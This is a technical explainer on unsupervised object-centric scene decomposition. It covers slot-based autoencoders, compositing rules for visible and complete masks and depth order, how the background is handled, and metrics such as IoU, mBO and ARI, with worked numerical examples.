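# Unsupervised object-centric scene decomposition: inferring objects, depth order, segmentation and background from images without labels

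## The task, its vocabulary and how success is scored

Unsupervised object-centric scene decomposition is the task of training a model on a large collection of unlabelled images so that it can describe any one image as a set of separate objects in front of a background. Researchers also call it perceptual grouping, object-centric learning or object-oriented learning. In *Compositional Scene Representation Learning via Reconstruction*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the practical reason for doing without labels, which is that drawing outlines and boxes by hand is slow and expensive, and people have done it for only a small share of existing images.

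Take a picture of a red cube partly hiding a blue ball on a grey floor. The pixel colours go into the model and nothing else does. For the cube and for the ball, four things should come out: a vector (a list of numbers) that captures what the object looks like, a visible mask that marks where it shows in the picture, a complete mask that marks its full outline, and a rank in the depth order. The rank places the cube in front of the ball; it is not a distance in metres. The floor should come out with a vector of its own and as a whole surface, continuing behind both objects. If the picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, the right answer might be this:

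| | Visible mask | Complete mask | Depth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 150 pixels | 150 pixels | 1 (nearest) |
| Blue ball | 60 pixels | 100 pixels | 2 |
| Grey floor | 814 pixels | 1,024 pixels | behind everything |

In most models, the weights of the visible masks add up to 1 at every pixel. Complete masks can overlap, as they do here on the 40 pixels of ball behind the cube. The picture shows only the cube there, so a model has to infer the hidden part of any complete mask. Other papers call visible and complete masks "modal" and "amodal", and Yuan and colleagues use "perceived shape" and "complete shape". Many models in the family, including some of the best known, produce only visible masks.

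### Autoencoders and slots

Nearly all of these models are autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the original image, so it needs no labels. The numbers in the list are latent variables, which are quantities that can't be observed directly and that the model infers to explain the image.

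An object-centric autoencoder represents an image with several vectors, called slots, instead of the single vector an ordinary autoencoder uses. Each slot is meant to describe one object or the background. The decoder turns every slot into its own picture and mask, and a compositing step combines these layers into one image. The number of slots limits how many objects the model can represent, but an image may contain fewer. *Object-Centric Image Generation with Factored Depths, Locations, and Appearances* (Anciukevičius, Lampert and Henderson, 2020) sets this number to the largest number of objects in each dataset, which is a small piece of outside knowledge. When an image has fewer objects, the model makes the spare ones transparent or places them outside the frame. Some models give the background a separate decoder, while others treat it as one more slot and don't label which slot it is.

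Many of the models are variational autoencoders. Here the encoder does not output one fixed value for each latent variable but a probability distribution over values, and training maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image and $z$ stands for the latent variables of all the objects and the background together. The encoder supplies $q(z\mid x)$, its estimate of the latent variables given the image. The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder, working from values drawn from that estimate, assigns high probability to the original image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler or KL term, measures how far the estimate strays from a prior $p(z)$, a distribution over the latent variables that does not depend on the image. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026)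 describes KL divergence as a non-negative measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

The KL term penalizes encoding detail about the image. Suppose the prior for one latent variable is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder outputs a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The KL term is then $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1)$. If the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every image, the term is zero, but the variable carries no information. If it specifies the variable more precisely, with mean 2 and variance 0.01, the term is about 3.8. Encoding a detail therefore lowers the total loss only when it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL term.

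The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it never exceeds the log-probability the model assigns to the image. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that the gap between the two is itself a KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the encoder's estimate and the exact distribution given by Bayes' rule. In practice people adjust the formula, for instance by changing the weight of the KL term, as Anciukevičius and colleagues do. Other models have no prior and are trained only to minimise the average squared difference between the image and its copy. Slot attention, an iterative procedure in which slots compete for parts of the image, comes from this second group.

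### Layers before neural networks

Vision researchers began describing images as stacks of overlapping layers decades ago. In *The 2.1-D Sketch*, Nitzberg and Mumford (1990) split an image into overlapping regions ordered by occlusion, using broken edges as evidence. In the example picture, the rim of the ball stops abruptly where it meets the cube, and an algorithm like theirs continues the rim behind the cube along a curve that is as short and gently bent as possible.

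*Representing Moving Images with Layers* (Wang and Adelson, 1994) applied layers to video and compared them to the clear celluloid sheets that animators paint and stack over a background. Each layer has an intensity map for brightness, an alpha map for opacity and a velocity map for motion. Computing images from layers is simple arithmetic, but recovering layers from images is hard because many different stacks produce the same images, including a single layer that holds everything. Wang and Adelson used motion to choose among them. They estimated the movement at each point, grouped regions that shared one simple motion, and accumulated each group over many frames. On a film of a garden, this recovered parts of a flower bed that a tree had hidden in some of the frames. A model given only single, still images faces the same ambiguity but has no motion to resolve it.

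Learning-based methods began with sprites, reusable flat shapes like those in computer graphics. The system in *Learning Flexible Sprites in Video Layers* (Jojic and Frey, 2001) needed only a video, the number of layers and the number of sprites. It learned each sprite's appearance and inferred the sprites' positions, masks and colours in every frame, including obstructed pixels. The number of possible explanations of a scene grows very quickly as objects are added, so the method in *Learning About Multiple Objects in Images* (Williams and Titsias, 2002) extracts objects one after another instead of searching over all combinations.

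Neural versions followed in the mid-2010s. Attend, Infer, Repeat, published by Eslami and colleagues in 2016, is a variational autoencoder that processes one part of the image at a time and pastes a decoded patch back in the same place. Anciukevičius and colleagues point out that it could only handle black backgrounds and objects that never overlap. Tagger, published by Greff and colleagues the same year, learned to group pixels into objects but did not model occlusion. So neither included the depth order that Nitzberg and Mumford had started from.

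### Test images

True outlines come in only after training, when researchers score the result. For that purpose rendered scenes are convenient, because the software that draws a scene can also export the exact outline of every object, hidden parts included. The datasets that come up most often are these:

- multi-dSprites: flat shapes such as hearts and squares, two to four to an image, in random colours and positions and stacked in random order.
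- CLEVR: rendered cubes, cylinders and spheres in two sizes, eight colours and two materials, on a plain grey ground.
- ClevrTex: scenes in the manner of CLEVR, but with rich textures on the objects and backgrounds.
- MOVi: rendered videos in several grades of difficulty. MOVi-C has everyday objects with complex textures on complex backgrounds and MOVi-D has more objects per scene, according to *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026); MOVi-E has a large number of small ones.
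- Pascal VOC: photographs, with outlines for twenty kinds of object.
- COCO: photographs of everyday scenes, often cluttered, with outlines for eighty kinds of object.
- ADE20K: photographs of indoor and outdoor places in which annotators labelled nearly every region, walls and sky included.

The usual outlines for the photographs cover only the visible parts of objects, so most tests of complete masks and depth order use rendered scenes. Papers that name the same dataset can also use different images. Anciukevičius and colleagues rendered their own variants of CLEVR. One has two or three large objects per image, and two others have three to five smaller ones. Yuan and colleagues used CLEVR images with three to six objects for training and more in one of the two test sets.

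### Scores

Intersection over union (IoU) compares a predicted mask with a true mask by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a predicted visible mask for the ball covers 50 of its 60 visible pixels and 10 pixels of floor. The intersection is 50 and the union is 70, so the IoU is 0.71. The calculation is the same for complete masks, but the true mask is the ball's full shape, including the hidden part. A model that predicted the visible part perfectly and used the same mask as its complete mask would score 1 on the visible mask and 60/100 = 0.6 on the complete one.

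Slots come in no fixed order, so scoring requires a rule for matching predicted masks to true objects. For mean IoU (mIoU), researchers usually pair them one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total overlap. Mean best overlap (mBO) drops the one-to-one rule and averages, over the true objects, the highest IoU that any predicted mask achieves with each. If a model puts the cube and the ball together in one 210-pixel mask, the cube's best overlap is 150/210 = 0.71 and the ball's is 60/210 = 0.29, which gives an mBO of 0.50. With one-to-one pairing, the merged mask is matched to the cube, the ball scores zero, and the average falls to 0.36.

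Two variants of mBO matter for photographs. As *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) explains, the instance version, mBOᵢ, treats two dogs as two true objects, while the class version, mBO_c, treats all the dog pixels in an image as one region. A model that cannot tell the dogs apart can still do well on the class version. Papers also differ in the quantity they call mBO. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) describes it as an average over predicted masks, not over true objects.

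The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, needs no pairing. It looks at every pair of pixels and asks whether the model and the truth agree on putting the two together or apart, then corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels that lie in true group $i$ and predicted group $j$, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those groups, and let $N$ be the number of pixels. Then

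$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\Big] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

where $\binom{n}{2}$ is the number of pairs among $n$ pixels. A perfect grouping scores 1, a random one about 0, and one worse than chance falls below 0. Six pixels are enough to see it work. Three belong to the cube and three to the ball, and the model wrongly puts one ball pixel with the cube. Truth and model agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%. But the sum over $n_{ij}$ is 4, the bracket is 6 + 7 = 13, and $E$ is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, so the ARI is 1.2/3.7 = 0.32. One misplaced pixel costs a great deal at this scale.

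The background can dominate ARI when the score is computed over a full image. If the earlier model that merges the cube and ball segments the floor perfectly, its ARI over all 1,024 pixels is 0.96, although it has failed to separate the only two objects. The foreground adjusted Rand index, FG-ARI, uses only the pixels that belong to objects, and on those the same model scores 0. (Yuan and colleagues report both versions, as ARI-A for all pixels and ARI-O for object pixels.) However, FG-ARI doesn't penalize a mask that spills across the floor, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) omits the score as potentially misleading. The spill does lower mBO, which counts background pixels, so many papers report both scores. On video, papers such as *TSA* (2026) compute FG-ARI over all frames at once, so a slot that switches from one object to another halfway through lowers the score even if every frame looks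 right on its own.

Depth order is simpler to score. Anciukevičius and colleagues take every pair of objects that overlap by at least 30 pixels and report the fraction for which the model puts the correct object in front. Guessing would score 50% on average, so a score of 70% is only 20 percentage points better than chance. They exclude pairs with little or no overlap because, when two objects do not overlap, either order produces the same image and training does not favor the true one. Yuan and colleagues instead weight each pair by its area of overlap. If a model orders one pair with a 90-pixel overlap correctly and another with a 30-pixel overlap incorrectly, it scores 50% on the first measure and 75% on the second, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

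This list omits reconstruction error, the quantity that training reduces. Yuan and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because earlier work had found it only weakly related to how useful the slots are for later tasks.

Some papers report IoU, mBO and ARI on a scale from 0 to 1 and others multiply by 100, so an FG-ARI of 0.68 is the same result as one of 68. *Dual-State Slot Attention* uses both conventions, with percentages in its main results and the 0-to-1 scale in a supplementary table.

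## How objects and background are combined into one image

The decoder turns each slot into a layer independently, so the layers for the cube, the ball and the floor are combined only in the last step, compositing. This step usually uses a fixed formula with no learned parameters, but the choice of formula determines whether a mask can include the hidden part of an object and whether the model has a depth order. How to treat the floor is a separate choice that causes a surprising amount of trouble.

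Each layer is either as large as the image or a smaller patch placed on it. IODINE, from Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019) in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, uses only full-size layers. Its decoder copies the slot's vector to every pixel position, attaches the position's coordinates, and passes the resulting grid through a few convolutions, which compute each output from a small neighbourhood of inputs. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) use the same design in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, where the decoder outputs red, green, blue and a raw mask value for each pixel. In *SPACE*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020) decode each object as a patch of 32 × 32 pixels with its own mask, then resize the patch and place it on a canvas of 128 × 128. They argue that patches suit compact objects but not things too irregular to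 fit in a box, such as a river, so their model, also named SPACE, uses full-size layers for the background. With both formats, the compositing step receives one colour and one mask value per layer at each pixel.

### One layer per pixel, or a blend

Let $a_k$ be the colour that layer $k$ proposes for a pixel, and $\pi_k$ its visible mask there, with the $\pi_k$ adding up to 1. Most models score the true colour $x$ in one of two ways. A spatial mixture uses

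$$p(x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,a_k,\sigma^2)$$

and a weighted sum uses

$$p(x)=\mathcal{N}\Big(x;\ \sum_k \pi_k a_k,\ \sigma^2\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x;a,\sigma^2)$ is the height at $x$ of a bell curve centred on $a$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the mixture, every pixel comes from a single layer, and $\pi_k$ is the probability that it is layer $k$. The weighted sum averages the proposed colours first and then compares the average with the truth. When $\sigma$ is fixed, maximising the second formula amounts to minimising the squared difference between image and copy, which is how Locatello and colleagues train slot attention. IODINE uses the mixture.

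Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.75, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two layers predict 1.0 and 0.5. With weights of one half each, the weighted sum fits the pixel perfectly, although neither layer has the right colour. A mixture compares each layer with the pixel separately, and both are off by 0.25. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the probability density is about 0.18, compared with 3.99 for the weighted sum. Changing the weights does not help, because both layers give the pixel the same density. The density rises only if the colour of one of the layers gets closer to 0.75.

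Training with a mixture therefore favours having a single layer predict each pixel correctly. Yuan and colleagues report in their survey that this usually makes the masks sharper. They write that with a weighted sum, the vector for one object is more likely to contain information about others, and artefacts appear where objects overlap when a model generates new images from random slots. However, the weighted sum is easier to train, especially in the early stages on difficult data. The mixture involves a hidden discrete choice at every pixel, and training can settle on a bad set of choices. One remedy in the survey is to start with the weighted-sum loss and gradually shift to the mixture loss.

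The two kinds of model can display identical pictures, since the mean of the mixture is also $\sum_k \pi_k a_k$, but they differ in what training rewards. Blending is sometimes correct, because a pixel on the smoothed edge of a rendered cube, or one that shows an object through glass, does combine two colours.

Some models don't fit either description neatly. The survey lists SPACE under weighted sums, but SPACE blends only its objects that way, into one foreground picture, and then combines that picture with the background as a mixture. Attend, Infer, Repeat adds its layers without requiring the weights to sum to 1. Two overlapping patches of brightness 0.6 would then give 1.2, which is brighter than white. This helps explain why the model needs objects that don't overlap and a black background.

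### Three rules for visible masks

Both pixel models need the weights $\pi_k$, and there are three common ways to compute them. The differences are easiest to see at a pixel where the cube hides the ball.

**Softmax.** The decoder gives each slot an unrestricted number $s_k$ at the pixel (a logit), and the weights are

$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The floor counts as one more slot. If the logits for cube, ball and floor are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. IODINE and slot attention both work this way. The rule is simple and easy to train, but it does not represent complete masks. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the weights unchanged, so the ball's logit of 1 shows only that the ball has less weight than the cube at this pixel, not that the ball extends there. The rule also has no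 depth variable. The survey recommends it when visible masks are enough, and notes that complete masks would need complicated heuristics that do not cover every case. IODINE's layers often contain plausible colours for the hidden part of an object, which Greff and colleagues present as a form of inpainting, but the model has no outline marking where the hidden part should end.

**Depth weights.** Here $s_k$ is a complete mask with values between 0 and 1, and each object also has a positive number $o_k$ that is larger for nearer objects. The background receives whatever no object covers, and the objects divide the rest:

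$$\pi_0=\prod_{j=1}^{K}(1-s_j),\qquad \pi_k=(1-\pi_0)\,\frac{s_k\,o_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j\,o_j}$$

Suppose a cube and a ball overlap at a pixel in front of the floor. Their complete masks there are 0.9 and 0.8, and their depth weights are 3 and 1. The floor's share of the pixel is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02. The remaining 0.98 is split between the objects in proportion to mask times depth weight, which is 2.7 for the cube and 0.8 for the ball. The cube's share is therefore 0.98 × 2.7/3.5 = 0.756, and the ball's is 0.98 × 0.8/3.5 = 0.224.

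**Stick-breaking.** This rule also starts from complete masks, but it takes the objects strictly from front to back. The nearest object breaks a fraction $s_1$ off a stick of length 1, the next takes a fraction $s_2$ of what remains, and the background keeps the last piece:

$$\pi_k=s_k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-s_j),\qquad \pi_0=\prod_{j=1}^{K}(1-s_j)$$

With the cube in front, the weights are 0.90 for the cube, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the ball and 0.02 for the floor. The survey gives the upper limit of the first product as $K-1$, where $K$ is the number of object layers. It should be $k-1$, so that the product runs only over the layers in front of layer $k$. With the printed limit, the three weights would be 0.09, 0.08 and 0.02, which add up to 0.19 instead of 1.

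| Rule | Cube | Ball | Floor | Complete masks | Depth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, logits 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | no | no |
| Depth weights 3 and 1 | 0.756 | 0.224 | 0.020 | yes | yes, from continuous weights |
| Stick-breaking, cube first | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | yes | yes, as a strict ranking |

The floor has the same weight in the last two rows, and it would keep that weight if the ball were in front. Depth order only affects how the objects share the part of the pixel that they cover.

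The depth-weight rule can make fully opaque objects look transparent. If the cube and the ball both have mask values of 1 and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the hidden ball still contributes a quarter of the colour where they overlap. The survey attributes this transparency to the inferred depth weights of different objects usually being close together. The ball's share falls below 1% only if the ratio of the weights exceeds 99 to 1. A common remedy is a temperature, a setting that exaggerates the differences between weights and becomes gradually more extreme during training. For instance, raising both weights to the fourth power changes their ratio from 3 to 1 to 81 to 1, which reduces the ball's share to 1.2%.

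SPACE uses a steep softmax over $100\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(-d_k)\cdot s_k$, where $d_k$ is the object's depth variable and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. (In the published pseudocode the minus sign comes before the 100, which would favour layers that are empty at the pixel.) If two opaque objects have sigmoid values of 0.60 and 0.50, the nearer one outweighs the other by about 22,000 to 1. At 0.51 and 0.50 the ratio is only 2.7 to 1, so the farther object shows through the nearer one.

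Transparency also creates an incentive for complete masks to be wrong. If the ball's complete mask shrinks to 0 behind the cube, the ghost disappears and the pixel shows only the cube, as it does in the image. Stick-breaking removes this incentive but doesn't reward a correct mask, because behind a fully opaque cube the ball has zero weight whether its complete mask is 0 or 1. So a model can use a rule that supports complete masks and still not learn the correct ones.

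Stick-breaking produces no ghosts, but it requires a depth order, which is discrete. A small change in a depth score usually leaves the order and therefore the image unchanged, so gradient-based training has no signal for which way to adjust the score. Trying every order of $K$ objects and keeping the one with the lowest reconstruction error takes $K!$ attempts, which is 2 for two objects, 720 for six and 3,628,800 for ten. The survey mentions alternatives that need less computation, such as picking the layers greedily one by one, or training a network to predict the order using estimators designed for discrete variables.

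OCLOC, the model in *Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning from Multiple Unspecified Viewpoints* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses different formulas for the image and for its gradient. It sorts the objects by a depth score and composites them with strict stick-breaking, but computes gradients as if the weights had come from the depth-weight formula, with the exponential of each score as $o_k$. In the worked pixel, scores of log 3 and 0 would give an image with weights of 0.90 and 0.08, and gradients based on 0.756 and 0.224. Raising the cube's score by 0.1 leaves the strict weights unchanged but raises the cube's soft weight to 0.773, and this change gives training a direction in which to adjust the score. The result is not the true gradient of the image, though the soft and strict versions place the same object in front.

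### The background as one more slot

IODINE and slot attention represent the background the same way they represent objects. All slots share one decoder, and reordering the slots doesn't change the image. This keeps the models simple and lets the same network decode any part of the scene, but no slot is labeled as background.

A single slot also may not hold the whole floor. If three slots all paint the floor the same grey, with brightness 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.5 however the masks divide the floor, and the mixture density is also the same for every division. The reconstruction term therefore does not favour keeping the floor in one slot. Locatello and colleagues found that slot attention typically spreads a uniform background over all the slots. They think this is probably a by-product of the attention mechanism, and they did not observe it harming object separation or reconstruction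 quality.

The usual score, FG-ARI, leaves out background pixels, so it does not show whether a model has split the background among slots. In the example picture, a model could separate the cube and ball perfectly but split the 814 floor pixels almost evenly among the cube's slot, the ball's slot and a spare one. Its FG-ARI would be 1, but its ARI over all pixels would be 0.03, close to the score of a random grouping. Locatello and colleagues report an ARI of 98.8% for slot attention on CLEVR6 (CLEVR scenes with up to six objects), and Greff and colleagues report 0.988 for IODINE. Both figures exclude the background.

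In *Unsupervised Foreground Extraction via Deep Region Competition*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2021) scored the publicly released IODINE model on CLEVR6 in two ways. On object pixels alone, its ARI was 94.4. They then converted its masks into a division between objects and background, using the better of two conversion methods, and the IoU was 19.9. In some images IODINE had spread the floor over every slot. This is a little surprising, because IODINE is a variational autoencoder and its KL term should discourage it from storing the floor's colour several times. A slot attention model that Yu and colleagues trained themselves reached an IoU of 83.6, so dividing the floor among slots does not always prevent an accurate conversion.

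Textured backgrounds cause a different failure. Greff and colleagues trained IODINE on images of textured handwritten digits against textured backgrounds. The model reproduced the background but mostly missed the digits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it grouped regions by colour instead of by object. Colour is not essential, since IODINE also succeeded on a greyscale version of CLEVR, but that version still has a plain floor. Locatello and colleagues expected slot attention to have the same problem with complicated backgrounds because it shares IODINE's decoder and reconstruction loss.

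### A separate network for the background

SPACE gives the background its own latent variables and its own decoder. The foreground part divides the image into a grid of cells, 16 × 16 in the larger version, and lets each cell describe at most one nearby object. For each cell the encoder infers whether an object is present, where it is and how large, how deep it lies, and what it looks like. SPACE merges all these objects into a foreground picture with a combined mask $\alpha$. The background part has $K$ components of its own, and the probability of a pixel is

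$$p(x)=\alpha\,p_{\mathrm{fg}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,p_k(x)$$

where the $\pi_k$ add up to 1 among the background components. The objects have first claim on each pixel, and the background components share the remainder. They share it by stick-breaking, but here the order is only the order in which the network produces the components, and a wall that comes before the floor is not necessarily in front of it.

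Lin and colleagues tested SPACE on frames from Atari video games and on rendered rooms with 4 to 8 or 18 to 24 objects. In the rooms, SPACE separated walls, ground and sky cleanly and found almost all the objects, while IODINE sometimes missed one. On the Atari frames, IODINE and GENESIS, another model that composites full-size layers, either missed the small game figures or put them all in one component. The evidence for the background segments is only visual. The numerical scores cover object boxes and counts, on which SPACE roughly matched SPAIR, an earlier grid-based model. In the crowded rooms, SPACE had an average precision of 0.893, compared with 0.907 for SPAIR.

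When objects and background have separate networks, the capacity of each network partly determines which one draws a given part of the image. For example, the shields in the game *Space Invaders* never move, so a strong background network could memorise them. SPAIR's background decoder treated them as background, while SPACE detected them as objects. Lin and colleagues attribute SPACE's result partly to its deliberately weak background decoder, and consider it desirable because the shields matter in the game. When they train one model on ten Atari games together, they hold $\alpha$ at 0.1 for the first 4,000 steps so that both networks have a chance to learn.

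Shadows are another borderline case, because a shadow lies on the floor but belongs, in a sense, to the object that casts it. On CLEVR, IODINE's slots contain each object together with its shadow. OCLOC has a latent vector for the background and a separate layer for each shadow. Its decoder first draws the empty floor. For each object, it then produces a shadow mask and a factor between 0 and 1 that darkens the floor inside the mask. It composites these darkened copies of the floor in depth order, then places the objects on top without their shadows.

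Yuan and colleagues compared OCLOC with a version without shadow layers, training both on several views of each scene. On two datasets of simple rendered scenes, the shadow layers raised the ARI over all pixels from 0.395 to 0.734 but lowered the ARI over object pixels from 0.903 to 0.859. On two datasets with more realistic objects and backgrounds, they improved both scores, from 0.429 to 0.831 over all pixels and from 0.884 to 0.934 over object pixels. The IoU of the complete masks rose from 0.444 to 0.606 on the simple datasets and from 0.514 to 0.707 on the more realistic ones.

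### Finding the background by competition

A separate network can help even when the model does not try to tell individual objects apart. The method of Yu and colleagues, Deep Region Competition, divides an image into two regions, all the objects together and everything else. Each region has its own generator, a decoder that turns a latent vector into colours and logits, and a softmax turns the two logits into weights $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The pixel model is a mixture, which makes it possible to calculate after the fact how far the foreground accounts for a pixel:

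$$\gamma_1=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(x;a_1,\sigma^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(x;a_1,\sigma^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(x;a_2,\sigma^2)}$$

If the foreground generator outputs 0.8 for the earlier pixel of brightness 0.75 and the background generator outputs 0.5, with equal weights and $\sigma$ = 0.1, then $\gamma_1$ is 0.95. Training moves $\pi_1$ towards this value, much as supervised training would move it towards a label. The foreground's colour then counts for more in the next correction, and the weight at each pixel gradually shifts to the generator that fits it better.

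However, competition alone is symmetrical, so the first generator could draw backgrounds and the second could draw birds. Yu and colleagues break the symmetry by assuming that backgrounds resemble texture and have little structure. The background generator produces a picture and a grid containing a pair of coordinates for each pixel. Each pixel in the final background takes its colour from the place in the picture given by its coordinates, and many pixels may copy the same place. This pixel re-assignment makes it easy to fill a large area with grass or foliage from a small part of the picture.

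The method has no encoder. Training alternates between two steps. With the generators fixed, the method searches for each image's latent vectors by taking many small, slightly random steps towards vectors that explain the image better. Then it holds the vectors fixed and adjusts the generators. One region could still absorb the entire image, so Yu and colleagues add a classifier that has to recover a category code from each generated region, which is impossible if the region is empty.

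They tested the method on photographs of birds, dogs and cars, on CLEVR6, and on multi-dSprites shapes in front of strongly textured backgrounds. The bird photographs come with human outlines. For dogs and cars, the reference masks are the output of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network that learned from human labels. The table gives the IoU of the foreground, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Birds | Dogs | Cars | CLEVR6 | Textured multi-dSprites |
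|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrabCut | 30.2 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 19.0 | 61.9 |
| ReDO | 46.5 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| IODINE | 30.9 | 54.4 | 51.7 | 19.9 | 7.3 |
| Slot attention | 35.6 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 83.6 | 7.3 |
| Deep Region Competition | 56.4 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 84.7 | 78.8 |

GrabCut is a classical algorithm that needs a box around the object but no training. ReDO learns by repainting the region it has selected and checking whether the image still looks real. The comparison favors ReDO, IODINE and slot attention, because they don't indicate which mask is the foreground and Yu and colleagues used whichever of the two possible assignments scored better. Deep Region Competition had to identify the foreground itself. These scores are for training images, but they hardly changed in a separate experiment with held-out photographs: 54.6 for birds, 72.3 for dogs and 70.8 for cars.

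Without pixel re-assignment, the score on birds falls from 56.4 to 21.8, lower than any other method in the table. Without the category classifier, it falls only to 48.7. The competition works only if the texture assumption holds, so a background with strong structure, such as a bookcase or a street front, would be a harder test than grass or sky. Transfer between categories is also uneven. A model trained on dogs scores 68.6 on cars, but one trained on birds scores only 45.1 on cars, below the 61.6 that GrabCut gets with no training. Because there is only one foreground region, the cube and the ball would share a single mask.

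### Finding the background by moving the foreground

An object can also be defined as something that could have been in a slightly different position. *Emergence of Object Segmentation in Perturbed Generative Models* (Bielski and Favaro, 2019) builds this idea into the compositing step. Its generator turns a random vector into a background picture $B$, a foreground picture $F$ and a mask $m$, then combines them as the weighted sum $(1-m)B+mF$. A discriminator network learns to tell the results from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

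On its own this teaches the generator nothing about objects. It can paint the same complete photograph in $B$ and $F$ and choose any mask, since blending two identical pictures changes nothing. Bielski and Favaro therefore move the foreground and its mask together by a small random distance $\Delta$ before compositing:

$$\hat{x}[p]=(1-m[p+\Delta])\,B[p]+m[p+\Delta]\,F[p+\Delta]$$

The generator produces its three outputs before the shift $\Delta$ is drawn, so the combined image has to look right for every shift. If $B$ and $F$ are the same photograph of a car, the shifted region no longer lines up with its surroundings. If the mask leaves out the bonnet, the bonnet stays behind when the rest of the car moves. If the mask includes a strip of road, the strip moves with the car and breaks the road markings. An empty mask would avoid all these errors by leaving the whole scene in $B$, so another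 loss term requires the mask to cover a minimum share of the image on average.

On generated car images of 64 × 64 pixels, the masks had an mIoU of 0.685, measured against Mask R-CNN's output. Without the shift, the mIoU was 0.039, far below the 0.428 for a mask covering the entire image. The shift has to be small, because shifts of up to a quarter of the image size lowered the mIoU to 0.144, presumably by putting cars in places where no car would be. Randomly varying the background's contrast raised the mIoU to 0.765. This is consistent with a weakness of the shifting test, which can miss a strip of plain grey road included in a car's mask because the strip can move with the car without leaving a visible trace.

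To segment real photographs, Bielski and Favaro then trained an encoder to find the random vector from which the frozen generator reproduces a given image. This method scored below GrabCut, with an mIoU of 0.540 against 0.559 on cars and 0.380 against 0.453 on birds. The bird figures are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues, whose GrabCut baseline scored only 30.2 on bird photographs. Bielski and Favaro also trained mainly on one category at a time, because the image generators of 2019 could not produce good pictures from mixed collections.

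*MOVE* (2022) applies the shift to the photograph itself. It cuts out the foreground with a predicted mask, fills the hole with an inpainting network, and pastes the foreground back at a shifted position. The discriminator could then recognise the composite by flaws in the inpainting and never learn to look for errors in the mask. To prevent this, *MOVE* gives the "real" examples the same kind of flaws by pasting the foreground of a real image back in its original place over an inpainted background. Inpainting flaws then no longer distinguish real examples from fakes, but mask errors do, because even a bad mask leaves no visible seam when the foreground isn't shifted.

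## How a network assigns parts of an image to objects

Compositing turns slots into an image. The encoder has to solve the inverse problem of finding vectors from which the decoder can reproduce a given image. One difficulty is that slots sharing one decoder are interchangeable. Swapping the vectors for the cube and the ball doesn't change the image, so neither the image nor the loss determines which slot should take which object. Three slots can hold the cube, the ball and the floor in 6 ways, and seven slots can hold seven things in 5,040 ways.

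An ordinary network with numbered outputs has to settle on which object goes in which slot. If it learns to put the leftmost object in slot 1, then when a ball moves past a cube, the two slots have to swap contents, even though the image has changed by only a pixel or so. Neural networks are bad at jumps like this. Locatello and colleagues tested such a network as a baseline, giving it the same image features as slot attention but having it write out all the slots directly, in a fixed order. On CLEVR6, its ARI over object pixels was 60.4%, compared with 98.8% for slot attention. On Tetrominoes, a dataset of images with three Tetris-like blocks, it averaged 25.1%, with a standard deviation of 34.3 points between training runs.

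The models below avoid a fixed numbering of objects. Some find objects one at a time or tie each slot to a place in the image, and others start the slots at random values, which then diverge.

### Boxes, one at a time or on a grid

AIR, the model introduced in *Attend, Infer, Repeat* (2016), finds objects one at a time. At each step, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, predicts whether the image contains another object. If so, it outputs the position and size of a box. A spatial transformer, a crop-and-resize operation through which gradients can pass, cuts out the contents of the box. An encoder turns this crop into a vector, and a decoder draws the object from the vector and pastes it back in the same place. *An Explicit Local and Global Representation Disentanglement Framework* (2020) points out that the number of steps also gives the number of objects,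 because each step handles one object.

AIR's prior gives each additional object the same probability $\alpha$, so the probability of exactly $n$ objects is $\alpha^n(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, a scene with two objects has probability 1/8. A third object can exist only if the first two do, and Yuan and colleagues note in their survey that this dependence makes it hard to infer whether each object exists. Finding objects one at a time also scales badly to crowded scenes, as *GMAIR* (2021) observes.

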